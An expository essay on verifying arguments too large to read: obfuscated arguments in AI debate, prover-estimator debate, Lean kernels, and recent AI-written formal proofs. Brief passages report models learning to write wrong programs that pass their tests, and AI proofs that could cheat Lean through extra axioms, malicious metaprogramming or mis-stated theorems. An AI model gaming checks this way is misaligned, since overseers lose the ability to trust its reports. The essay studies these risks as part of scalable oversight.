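Suppose that exactly one of the 1,000 leaves in Alice's tree is false, and that neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob is sure that her conclusion is wrong, perhaps because he has a sound argument for the opposite. But he has to pick a branch, and every leaf seems equally likely to be the false one. If he guesses, he loses the debate 999 times out of 1,000.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. They had been running debates between people and had closed several other loopholes, but they could not close this one. The judge can't side with Bob whenever he insists that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic of a sound tree would say the same thing. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other doesn't, and a leaf that is almost certainly true.

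Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. But Alice can claim that it is, by arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. If he could always tell which, he could narrow the range until he found a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to factor RSA-2048 on an ordinary computer. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because Alice's argument looks so different from an honest one.

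Their debates about physics were more worrying. The researchers could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. To do this, the dishonest debater picks a plausible supporting claim that would be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They then argue for that claim in the same way, and repeat this many times until they are either defending something true or have made enough false assumptions to prove whatever they like. Honest arguments could look just as bad. One had about 30 parts with less than half of its tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a claim at the end of a branch to side with the honest debater.

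An expert may also know that an answer is right without having an argument that a layperson could check. Experts use concepts that compress much experience, and may trust those concepts because they have worked before. Spelling all of this out in small steps can produce a tree so unlike the expert's own thinking that the expert can't find the errors in it. Any decomposition faces this problem, because someone has to break what the expert knows into pieces small enough to check separately.

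Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely on debate only when a random search would find a flaw. A random search can do this if the tree is small, or if its conclusion would still hold despite a few errors. Suppose a conclusion fails only when at least 200 of the tree's 1,000 leaves are false. If it has failed, a judge who checks 20 random leaves has a 99% chance of finding a false one. If one false leaf is enough to make the conclusion fail, and only one is false, the same judge has a 2% chance of finding it.

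### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. An earlier proposal had required Alice to write out her entire argument in terms that the judge could follow, which gives up most of what debate saves. In the new version Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, and a debate goes like this:

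1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into supports, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks one support for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the last two steps on that support until they reach a leaf, which the human judge decides.

In each round, Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong. The larger the error, the more points she gains or loses. Before the last round, no judge gives the true answer, so Alice is scored by comparing Bob's probability for a claim with what his new probabilities for its supports imply. She therefore gains points by catching him in an inconsistency.

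In the obfuscated tree, one of the ten top supports is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. At the next level his estimate is off by about 1 point, and at the leaves by about 0.1. Alice gains almost nothing, and she is now the one at a disadvantage because she can't find the flaw in her own argument.

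The main theorem has two halves, both of which use ρ, a measure of how sensitive each claim is to errors in its supports, and d, the number of levels. In the first half, Alice is honest and knows the answer to every part of her argument. If her argument is stable, meaning that ρ is small, her average score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. In the second half, Alice may be lying. Whatever strategy she uses, Bob has one that needs only moderately more computing power and limits her average score to P/ρ^(d+1) plus a small amount, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly. So she scores less when she lies more, and this half holds even if her arguments are unstable.

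More exactly, suppose each support in an argument has at most a small probability ε of being switched from its true answer. The argument has stability ρ if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all ten of its supports, ρ is 10, because an error in any one would overturn it.

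This greatly affects how useful the method is. The number of debates needed before Alice's lies put her at a noticeable disadvantage is roughly ρ^d. With three levels and ρ = 4, that is 64. With ρ = 10 it is 1,000, the same as the number of leaves, so the new rules save nothing for a strict proof in which every line matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims to Lean and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Wide trees are also a problem because the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of supports per claim. This factor is 64 for two supports and about a billion for ten.

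An earlier version of the theorem, the paper's main result, was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors. The acknowledgements credit Lean with exposing one author's incomplete understanding of the proof.

The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing it requires the true answers in advance, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy. The guarantee covers average scores over many questions, so the judge may still be misled about any one of them. It also assumes that the human judge is right about the leaves. Finally, the rules reject an honest Alice's argument if it is unstable. This is safer than accepting false arguments, but nobody knows how many important questions have stable ones, so the rules may exclude many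 of the answers people most want to check.

### Errors that no part contains

A critic of decomposition can object that some errors, such as a word changing its meaning between parts, aren't in any single part. If "safe" means "has passed its tests" in one branch of a tree and "will never cause harm" in another, every judge may approve their own step even though the conclusion is false. Something similar happened in practice when the hand turned into a marriage proposal and the activists turned into teenagers.

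Comparing every leaf with every other would reveal some of these errors, but 1,000 leaves make 499,500 pairs, which would take about 25,000 hours at three minutes each. It takes far less time to define each important term in advance and show the definition to everyone who judges a claim containing that term. Each judge then compares one use with one definition, and a shift in meaning becomes a local error. This requires someone to realise which terms need defining.

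Debaters in Barnes and Christiano's experiments exploited ambiguous words, so Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater as it was at that moment. The opponent can later question the copy about the meaning of a word such as "safe". The copy has no record of which branch the debate has followed since, so it can't tailor its answer. If its answers conflict, the opponent shows the conflict to the judge. AI witnesses have this advantage over human ones, who can't be copied. Barnes and Christiano also let debaters argue about whether an argument's parts support its conclusion, because the parts can all be true but jointly misleading.

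Both remedies bring distant parts of a text together so that a judge can compare them. They work well when two statements conflict, provided that some debater has noticed the conflict. They help much less when the evidence is spread thinly, as when resentment builds slowly through a novel, or a review praises a film over two paragraphs although no single sentence is praise. In such cases, a fair sample of the evidence is nearly the whole text. The objection therefore succeeds against decomposition as a general method, but it is much weaker when the material being divided is an argument with fixed definitions and explicit assumptions.

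### A proof that belongs to a group

About 100 mathematicians divided up the proof of a single theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its original proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles, published mostly between 1955 and 2004.

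Probably nobody has ever known the whole proof in detail. Specialists knew their own parts and trusted colleagues for the rest, and other mathematicians have used the theorem for decades. The philosophers Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell argue that any account of how people know this theorem must include the community that proved it. On that view, a group can know an argument even if no single member knows all of it.

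The community also made a mistake that a single reader of the whole might have caught. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. But one large case depended on a long manuscript that its author had neither finished nor published. The people who had checked the other parts had no reason to notice that this one was missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. A blueprint like those used in Lean projects would have marked the case as unproved.

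A slower danger is that the specialists will retire. The articles assume techniques that specialists learned from one another, and few younger mathematicians took up the subject once its main problem seemed to be solved. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to rewrite the proof in a single series of books that outsiders could follow. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared, and by 2023 the series had ten volumes and was still incomplete. If the last specialists retire before anyone finishes the rewrite, a reader of the original articles may have nobody to ask whether a missing step is a real gap or something that every expert in 1980 knew how to fill.

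## Can a machine check an argument that no person can read?

A proof assistant accepts a proof as complete only when every step is there, so nobody has to ask a specialist whether a missing step is a real gap. A computer can also check millions of steps without fatigue. But someone has to translate the argument into the software's language, and people still have to decide whether the translated claim is the one they care about.

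### What the kernel does with a proof

Lean treats a claim as a type, which is a category of objects, and a proof of the claim as an object of that type. Checking the proof means confirming that the object has the right type. This is a complete Lean proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement that, for any two claims p and q, a proof h of "p and q" leads to a proof of "q and p" (the symbol ∧ means "and"). The second line gives that proof. A proof of "p and q" is a pair, in which h.left proves p and h.right proves q, and the angle brackets pair them in the opposite order.

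The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks whether each step is valid. Here the statement requires a proof of q followed by a proof of p. The kernel looks up h, finds that its right half proves q and its left half proves p, and accepts the pair. If the halves had been in their original order, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because it would have found a proof of p where it needed a proof of q. Longer proofs also use axioms and earlier theorems, and the kernel confirms that each one applies.

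People rarely write out every step themselves. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) explains a three-line proof in another proof assistant, HOL Light. The theorem is that dividing m by n leaves a remainder of m exactly when m is smaller than n or n is zero (HOL Light defines the remainder as m when n is zero). The first line names the theorem, the second states it, and the third lists four earlier theorems and calls a search program that works out how to combine them. One of the four is that the remainder is always smaller than n unless n is zero, so if the remainder is m and n is not zero, m must be smaller than n.

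A bug in the search program can't make HOL Light accept a false theorem, because the kernel still checks whatever the program finds. Proofs written by an AI model must pass the same check, so nobody needs to trust the model to trust the result.

### Why length hardly matters

A person is more likely to miss an error the longer an argument gets, but a proof assistant's kernel doesn't make random slips. It applies the same rules to every line, so a proof of ten million lines takes longer to check than one of ten lines but is almost as trustworthy.

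A longer proof is slightly less trustworthy because the kernel that checks it is a program and may have a bug, which a longer proof has more chances to trigger. A dishonest author could also write an invalid proof that exploits the bug. Lean has had bugs, and Hindustan Times explains that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages because a mistake in one is unlikely to be in another. *Lean Kernel Arena* tests these programs on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. The programs could still share a mistake if their programmers all misunderstood the same rule.

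Trust also depends on what a proof assumes. Lean has three standard axioms: two claims are equal if each implies the other, an element can be chosen from any collection that isn't empty, and equivalent objects can be treated as equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. An author can add more axioms, but if one contradicts the others, anything can be proved. When an author writes "sorry" in place of a proof, Lean records the gap as an extra axiom. Lean can also accept the result of a calculation done by an ordinary compiled program without checking it in the kernel, which adds an axiom too.

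The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks. Each one in this table also catches everything caught by those above it:

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Two blue ticks beside the theorem in the editor | Gaps in the theorem's own proof, and honest bugs in tools that help to write proofs |
| A list of the axioms used | Gaps in earlier results that the proof relies on, and extra axioms |
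| lean4checker, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Code that slips in theorems without showing them to the kernel |
| Comparator, which also checks the statement and can use a second kernel | Deliberate attempts to deceive, and bugs in only one of the kernels |

The blue ticks are enough for everyday work, but the Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. This precaution is sensible because models can learn to exploit the tests they are trained on. Wen and colleagues trained models on two simple tests, and the models learned to write wrong programs that passed them. A model rewarded for every proof that Lean accepts could similarly learn to exploit a weakness in Lean.

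### Worthless certificates

Terence Tao wrote in early 2026 that a Lean proof can justify extremely high confidence in a result, but that a supposed "Lean certificate" from an AI may be worthless if no Lean expert supervised the work. His list of ways this can happen has two items:

1. The proof uses axioms beyond the standard three, or malicious metaprogramming (code that changes how Lean itself behaves).
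2. The formal statement contains a subtle error, so that the AI can prove it on a technicality. This is a particular risk if an AI wrote the statement too.

Lean users have built tools to address the first problem. *SafeVerify* compares the AI's submission with a file written by a trusted person, which contains the statement and its definitions with "sorry" in place of the proof. It runs both files through the kernel again and checks that the submission proves the same statement, with the same definitions, using only the standard axioms. *Comparator*, a later tool, does a similar check but builds the submission in an isolated environment, so that hostile code can't interfere, and can then run the proof through a second kernel.

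Neither tool can check whether the trusted person wrote the right statement. Jason Rute, who has pressed for better ways to check AI proofs, made this point in the online discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025). Another participant, Boris Alexeev, called wrong statements the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

### What people still have to read

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Its formal statement fits on one line, and anyone who knows school algebra can understand it. Someone who has read that line and trusts Lean's definitions of whole numbers and powers doesn't need to read a proof that Lean has checked to know that the theorem is true. The same would apply to a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement is also short.

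But the names in a formal statement don't guarantee its meaning. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and that an author can redefine the whole numbers so that a different statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, have written and checked statements of both the Riemann Hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem. For a theorem that isn't in Mathlib, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

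Experts also make mistakes when they write formal statements. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of formal statements of seven famous problems, and a review in September 2026 found serious faults in several. The Hodge conjecture is about geometric shapes defined by equations, but the collection's definitions accidentally implied that these shapes had no points, which made the conjecture trivially true. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard proved this in Lean. In the statement of P versus NP, a mistake in the definition of certificates put every problem in NP. The collection also leaves out the combined claim "P equals NP or P does not equal NP", which Lean would accept at once because every claim is either true or false.

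A kernel can't detect such faults, because the proofs do follow from the definitions. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) suggests that people extract the main theorem and every definition it depends on, and read them without the proofs. People can also test a definition by proving simple facts that should follow from it, as the Liquid Tensor team did. A proof that every shape has no points would have exposed the mistake in the Hodge statement.

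How much a person must read depends on the theorem rather than on the length of its proof. When an AI formalised a strengthened version of the prime number theorem in 2025, the theorem's statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib. But some statements are too large to read, such as the main one in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which involved thousands of definitions.

### From four colours to Fermat

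Mathematicians faced proofs too large to check by hand long before AI systems could write them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check. Many mathematicians disliked having to trust a program that might contain a mistake. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, based on a later version of the argument with 633 arrangements. Anyone who accepted this proof had to trust Coq's kernel, but not the original program.

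In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a grocer's pile of oranges. The proof had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. After about four years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but could not certify all of it. Hales started a project to write a formal proof, which his team finished in August 2014 using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle.

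Writing such proofs used to be very slow. Bernstein quotes Hales's 2008 benchmark of one week of human work per textbook page. At that rate, the 129 pages of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take one person two and a half years, not counting the centuries of earlier mathematics the proof relies on. In 2024, Buzzard began leading a multi-year effort to formalise it.

In 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, with only occasional instructions from a person about which part to do next. The finished proof uses only the three standard axioms, and Comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib. At 50 lines a page it would fill 260,000 pages, about 2,000 times the length of Wiles's paper, although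 it includes much of the background that Wiles could cite. Within days the computer scientist Lance Fortnow remarked in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that it had "hardly caused a stir".

Claude's first attempts failed because the copies lost track of the state of the project. The copies succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that kept a graph of all the theorem statements and how they depended on one another. Like human teams, which use similar blueprints, they needed an external record to build something larger than any one of them could keep track of.

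### A correct theorem beside an unchecked paper

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that, under the equations that describe how fluids flow, a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. OpenAI published both the Lean version and a 166-page paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof but had learned very little from the paper.

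Four weeks later, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) reported that the two versions do not match. They introduced the problem with a much smaller theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof that claimed the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². When x is 0, that product is −1, but the expression is 1. They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. The chatbot instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have concluded that the original argument was right.

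This happens because an AI that formalises a proof usually keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the statement, but doesn't compare the code with the written argument. If that argument contains a mistake, the AI can succeed only by replacing the faulty part.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, Lemma 8.6 bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on) using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof bound the same quantity with different formulas, derived by different methods. There the paper cites a theorem from the literature that the Lean proof does not use.

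None of this is a reason to doubt the theorem. The kernel accepted a complete proof of the formal statement, and Anders Hansen told the Hindustan Times (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*) that he thought the code accurately reflected a solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the mismatches they describe may be harmless.

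The mismatch matters to anyone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true, because Lean has not checked the paper. A mathematician who uses Lemma 8.6 on another problem would be relying on the stronger version, which the code doesn't prove. Timothy Chow, who took part in the discussion Rute began, had warned that matching a minor lemma in a preprint to its Lean version is much harder than checking the statement of a famous conjecture. Many experts have examined the famous statement, but perhaps nobody has compared the two versions of the lemma.

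AI systems could translate the Lean proof back into English, but people would then have to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a task they show to be harder than deciding whether programs halt. Their proof doesn't establish how hard it is to compare one particular paper with its code. They asked a chatbot about the two passages that worried them, and it described each discrepancy in just over three minutes, but confirming the answers by hand took them far longer. It may take less work to link each lemma in a paper to the Lean theorem that is supposed to match it, as blueprints do, and have an AI list every difference for people to review.

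### The manuscript that nobody could compare

Hansen's team could find the mismatch because OpenAI had published both versions. In October 2026 the company announced a result about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, but did not release the proof. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, by Peter Woit of Columbia University's mathematics department, quotes OpenAI's timeline, which says its models produced the written proof on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October. The manuscript ran to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before anyone else saw it.

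Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Its members had checked that the formal statement matched the problem, and they released about a million lines of Lean. They withheld the manuscript, which they did "not claim to fully understand". Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that they released it later that month after widespread criticism. Until then, outsiders could confirm that the Lean proof was valid but could not compare it with the written argument.

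Releasing the code also started a dispute about the formal statement. The Yang–Mills problem asks for a proof that the theory exists and has a further property. OpenAI said it had proved existence. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit objected that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes a weak kind of existence unless the solver also establishes other properties. He argued that OpenAI had proved only this weak kind. The committee had judged that the result cleared the first part of the problem. More computer checking can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the proof establishes.

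### Beyond mathematics

People can use the same tools wherever they can write down exactly what they want. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that programmers have already used proof assistants to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. Bernstein admires one example, John Harrison's proof about a very fast encryption program. In the statement, Harrison defines the machine's instructions and the mathematical function that the program should compute, and claims that the program always gives the right answer. The proof covers all possible inputs, of which testing could cover only a tiny fraction.

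A machine-checked proof guarantees only the properties included in its statement. A program can compute an encryption function correctly and still reveal the secret key if its running time depends on the key. If the statement doesn't cover timing, the proof doesn't rule this out. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions, for instance about how the verified code would interact with the unverified software around it.

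Precise statements are harder to write in science than in mathematics. Tyler Josephson, who was planning a large project to formalise science, said in Rute's discussion that the project would need many new definitions and that scientific literature is much less precise than mathematics. The claim that a plan is safe is even harder to write precisely, because nobody agrees on a formal statement of it. Wentworth could not write down what would make a refrigerator best for him, and safety is a much broader criterion.

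Some researchers nevertheless want proofs that AI systems are safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification.

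Suppose an AI controls a chemical reactor that must stay below 300°C. According to a model of the reactor, the temperature never rises by more than 2°C a second, and cooling stops the rise within 5 seconds. If a simple program outside the AI always turns on the cooling at 280°C, the temperature can't go above 280 + 2 × 5 = 290°C. This is true whatever the AI is trying to do, and nobody has to understand how the AI works.

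The main attraction of the approach is that people could use an AI they don't trust to design the controls and write the proof, since a kernel would reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. A proof also covers every situation the model allows, including ones nobody thought to test. The effort of writing the proofs used to be a serious objection, but the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days makes that objection much weaker.

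The model and the specification are harder to get right. If a blocked pipe lets the temperature rise by 5 degrees a second, the reactor reaches 305°C even though the proof is valid, because the model was wrong. If the reactor stays cool but leaks poisonous gas, the controls still meet the specification, which covers only temperature. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems far too complex to model accurately enough.

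Defenders reply that the model needn't be perfect. It can allow for a wide range of possibilities, and the proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Sensors can also detect readings that should be impossible according to the model and trigger a switch to a simpler backup system. These are good answers for a reactor, because engineers understand its physics well, but they are much less convincing for a plan that depends on how millions of people will react, or on an AI that may look for actions its designers left out of the model.

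A proof that such a plan was safe would also need a very long formal statement, because it would have to include the model of the world. A person relying on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only has to read the theorem's one-line statement, but people relying on a safety proof would have to read and judge a description of biology, economies and human behaviour that might run to millions of lines.

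## Can an explanation too large to read be condensed without losing what matters?

A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem is true however long its proof is, but people who want to know why it is true need something short enough to read. Mathematicians have often produced it. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published an argument of about 500 pages that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every fifth-degree equation. Mathematicians mostly ignored the argument, which had a gap. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof.

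The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 shrank by a larger factor in five days.

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs where the function equals zero. These inputs are complex numbers, so each has a real part and an imaginary part. Riemann suspected that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers. If he was right, the number of primes below any given number stays about as close to the standard estimate as possible.

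Alpöge began serious work on the problem with an internal version of Claude on 6 October. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the breakthrough to 15 November. On 20 November he published a four-page note and 14 compressed archives containing 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. That was about seven times the size of Mathlib, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, and only one file contained comments.

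There was no paper. In his note, Alpöge put a written version at more than 250,000 pages and said it would be inappropriate to post such unreadable "slop". Three days later he said the figure was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he finds large numbers funny and hadn't expected anyone to take this one literally. He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Nobody has published a reliable figure for the length of a full written version. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts it at 60,000 pages but gives no source.

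Volunteers started checking the code at once. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They had confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib states it, and that the proof is valid. They ran several checkers on an inert export, a plain record of the proof's steps that can't run any code. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid proof.

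Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of his own checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also checked whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which helps test whether the formal statement means what it should. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the export in about 28 minutes, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Another, lean4lean, at first stopped on five files that exceeded its limit on computing steps, but passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a few extra checks were still running on 22 November, including one of the complete export by Lean's official kernel. The completed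 checks had found no errors.

The five theorems go beyond Riemann's own conjecture to also cover Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. They do not extend to the broader families of functions for which mathematicians expect something similar.

Understanding AI observes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. Confidence in the theorem therefore became very high within a day or two, though hardly anyone knew how the proof worked. Reading it at ten seconds a line, which is rarely enough time to check a line, would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work.

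### Trimming and rewriting

Alpöge expected the argument to be "massively simplified, likely immediately", according to the note reproduced in the newsletter thezvi. Volunteers set up a project called rh-trim to examine and shrink the code. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including many established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

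The volunteers then used software to look for theorems and definitions that the main results don't depend on. Deleting all of them would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

Automatic trimming achieves so little because it can delete only what nothing else uses. Later steps relied on most of the original proof, so trimming couldn't remove it, even though a different proof could do without it. Similarly, a traveller flying from London to Paris by way of Tokyo can't cancel one flight and keep the rest of the journey intact. Shortening the trip requires finding a different route, such as the direct train.

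On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published two much shorter versions that he and his colleagues had produced with Claude. Sernau said he couldn't reveal much about the method, but he described its main idea. They replaced names with their definitions until they had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then repackaged the result under new names. For example, suppose one file defines a quantity as twice n, and another file thousands of lines away takes half of it. Each file looks reasonable by itself. Once the name is replaced with its definition, the second file contains "half of twice n", which is just n, so both definitions can be removed.

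Some parts needed new arguments. For example, Sernau's team removed everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory. Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation, and the people involved mostly gave direction and suggestions.

Press reports give different sizes for the same files, depending on whether they include comments and blank lines. HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis*, for instance, puts the compact version at 113,000 lines, while most others say 76,000:

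| Version | Files | Lines of code | All lines, including comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | about 15 million | 17.4 million |
| Readable | 801 | about 300,000 | about 477,000 |
| Compact | 792 | about 76,000 | about 113,000 |

Sernau's own figure for the original is 15 million lines, which presumably excludes blank lines. The widely reported cut of 99.6% compares 76,000 lines without comments to 17.4 million total lines. A like-for-like comparison gives a cut of between 99.3% and 99.5%, so the counting method makes little difference.

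At ten seconds a line, a person could read the compact code in 211 hours, or just over five working weeks, and the readable version in about five months. At three minutes a line, one person could get through the compact code in under two years, while checking the original by hand would take more than 400 years.

These figures are for a reader who already knows every concept in the proof, and nobody does. In the experiments with imaginary aliens, an unfamiliar concept slowed people down more than an extra line did. Sernau's team made the readable version four times as long as the shortest one, so they evidently did not think the shortest would be the easiest to follow.

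### What a second check protects

Sernau's versions prove the same five theorems as the original and use the same three axioms. His team ran them through Lean's kernel, Comparator and several independent checkers. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, announced the next day that he had checked the compact version and the software had found no errors. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

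Condensing a formal proof is safe because the proof assistant's kernel checks each new version from scratch. An AI can therefore try thousands of risky simplifications and keep the ones that pass, and nobody has to trust the version it started from.

The check protects only the five statements, but people may want other things from a proof. Readers would learn little from the compact version about how Claude first reached the theorem, because parts of it follow a different route. The compact version may also leave out a theory that the original built up in Lean and that a mathematician might want to use on another problem.

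A kernel also ignores comments. Of the 477,000 lines in the readable version, about 177,000 are comments or blank lines. Claude wrote the comments to explain the code to people, but no test checks them, so the file would still pass if a comment described a lemma wrongly.

### Turning the code back into mathematics

Alpöge's note contained one clue to the main idea. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov in a different setting, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov's method shows that a set of points is small by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated root at every point in the set. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if it has a root repeated ten times at every point, the set has at most 100 points.

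Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Alpöge and Claude looked for one in theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Rubinstein set out the core of the proof in 15 steps, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises. The steps connect the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These two properties can conflict. For example, a non-negative whole number that is divisible by 2^100 but smaller than 2^100 can only be zero. In the proof, a much more elaborate conflict of this kind leads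 to estimates involving the exponent 1/2, which is the real part the hypothesis assigns to the nontrivial zeros.

Fifteen steps are few enough for a specialist to learn, much as SF learned to remember a long string of digits as a few groups of groups. But an outline doesn't show that the steps work. Rubinstein has also written a longer account with help from the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. Its second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and is incomplete, because several intermediate results still lack proofs that people can readily follow.

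Other accounts are longer. The rh-lean-roadmap project published one of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared one of 1,155. Readers can follow the argument in both step by step and connect it with the Lean proof. According to Head Topics, Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, had predicted that a readable version would need at most 10,000 pages and perhaps fewer than 1,000. These two accounts came close to the lower figure within about ten days. However, AI did much of the writing, and nobody has finished an independent human review of either.

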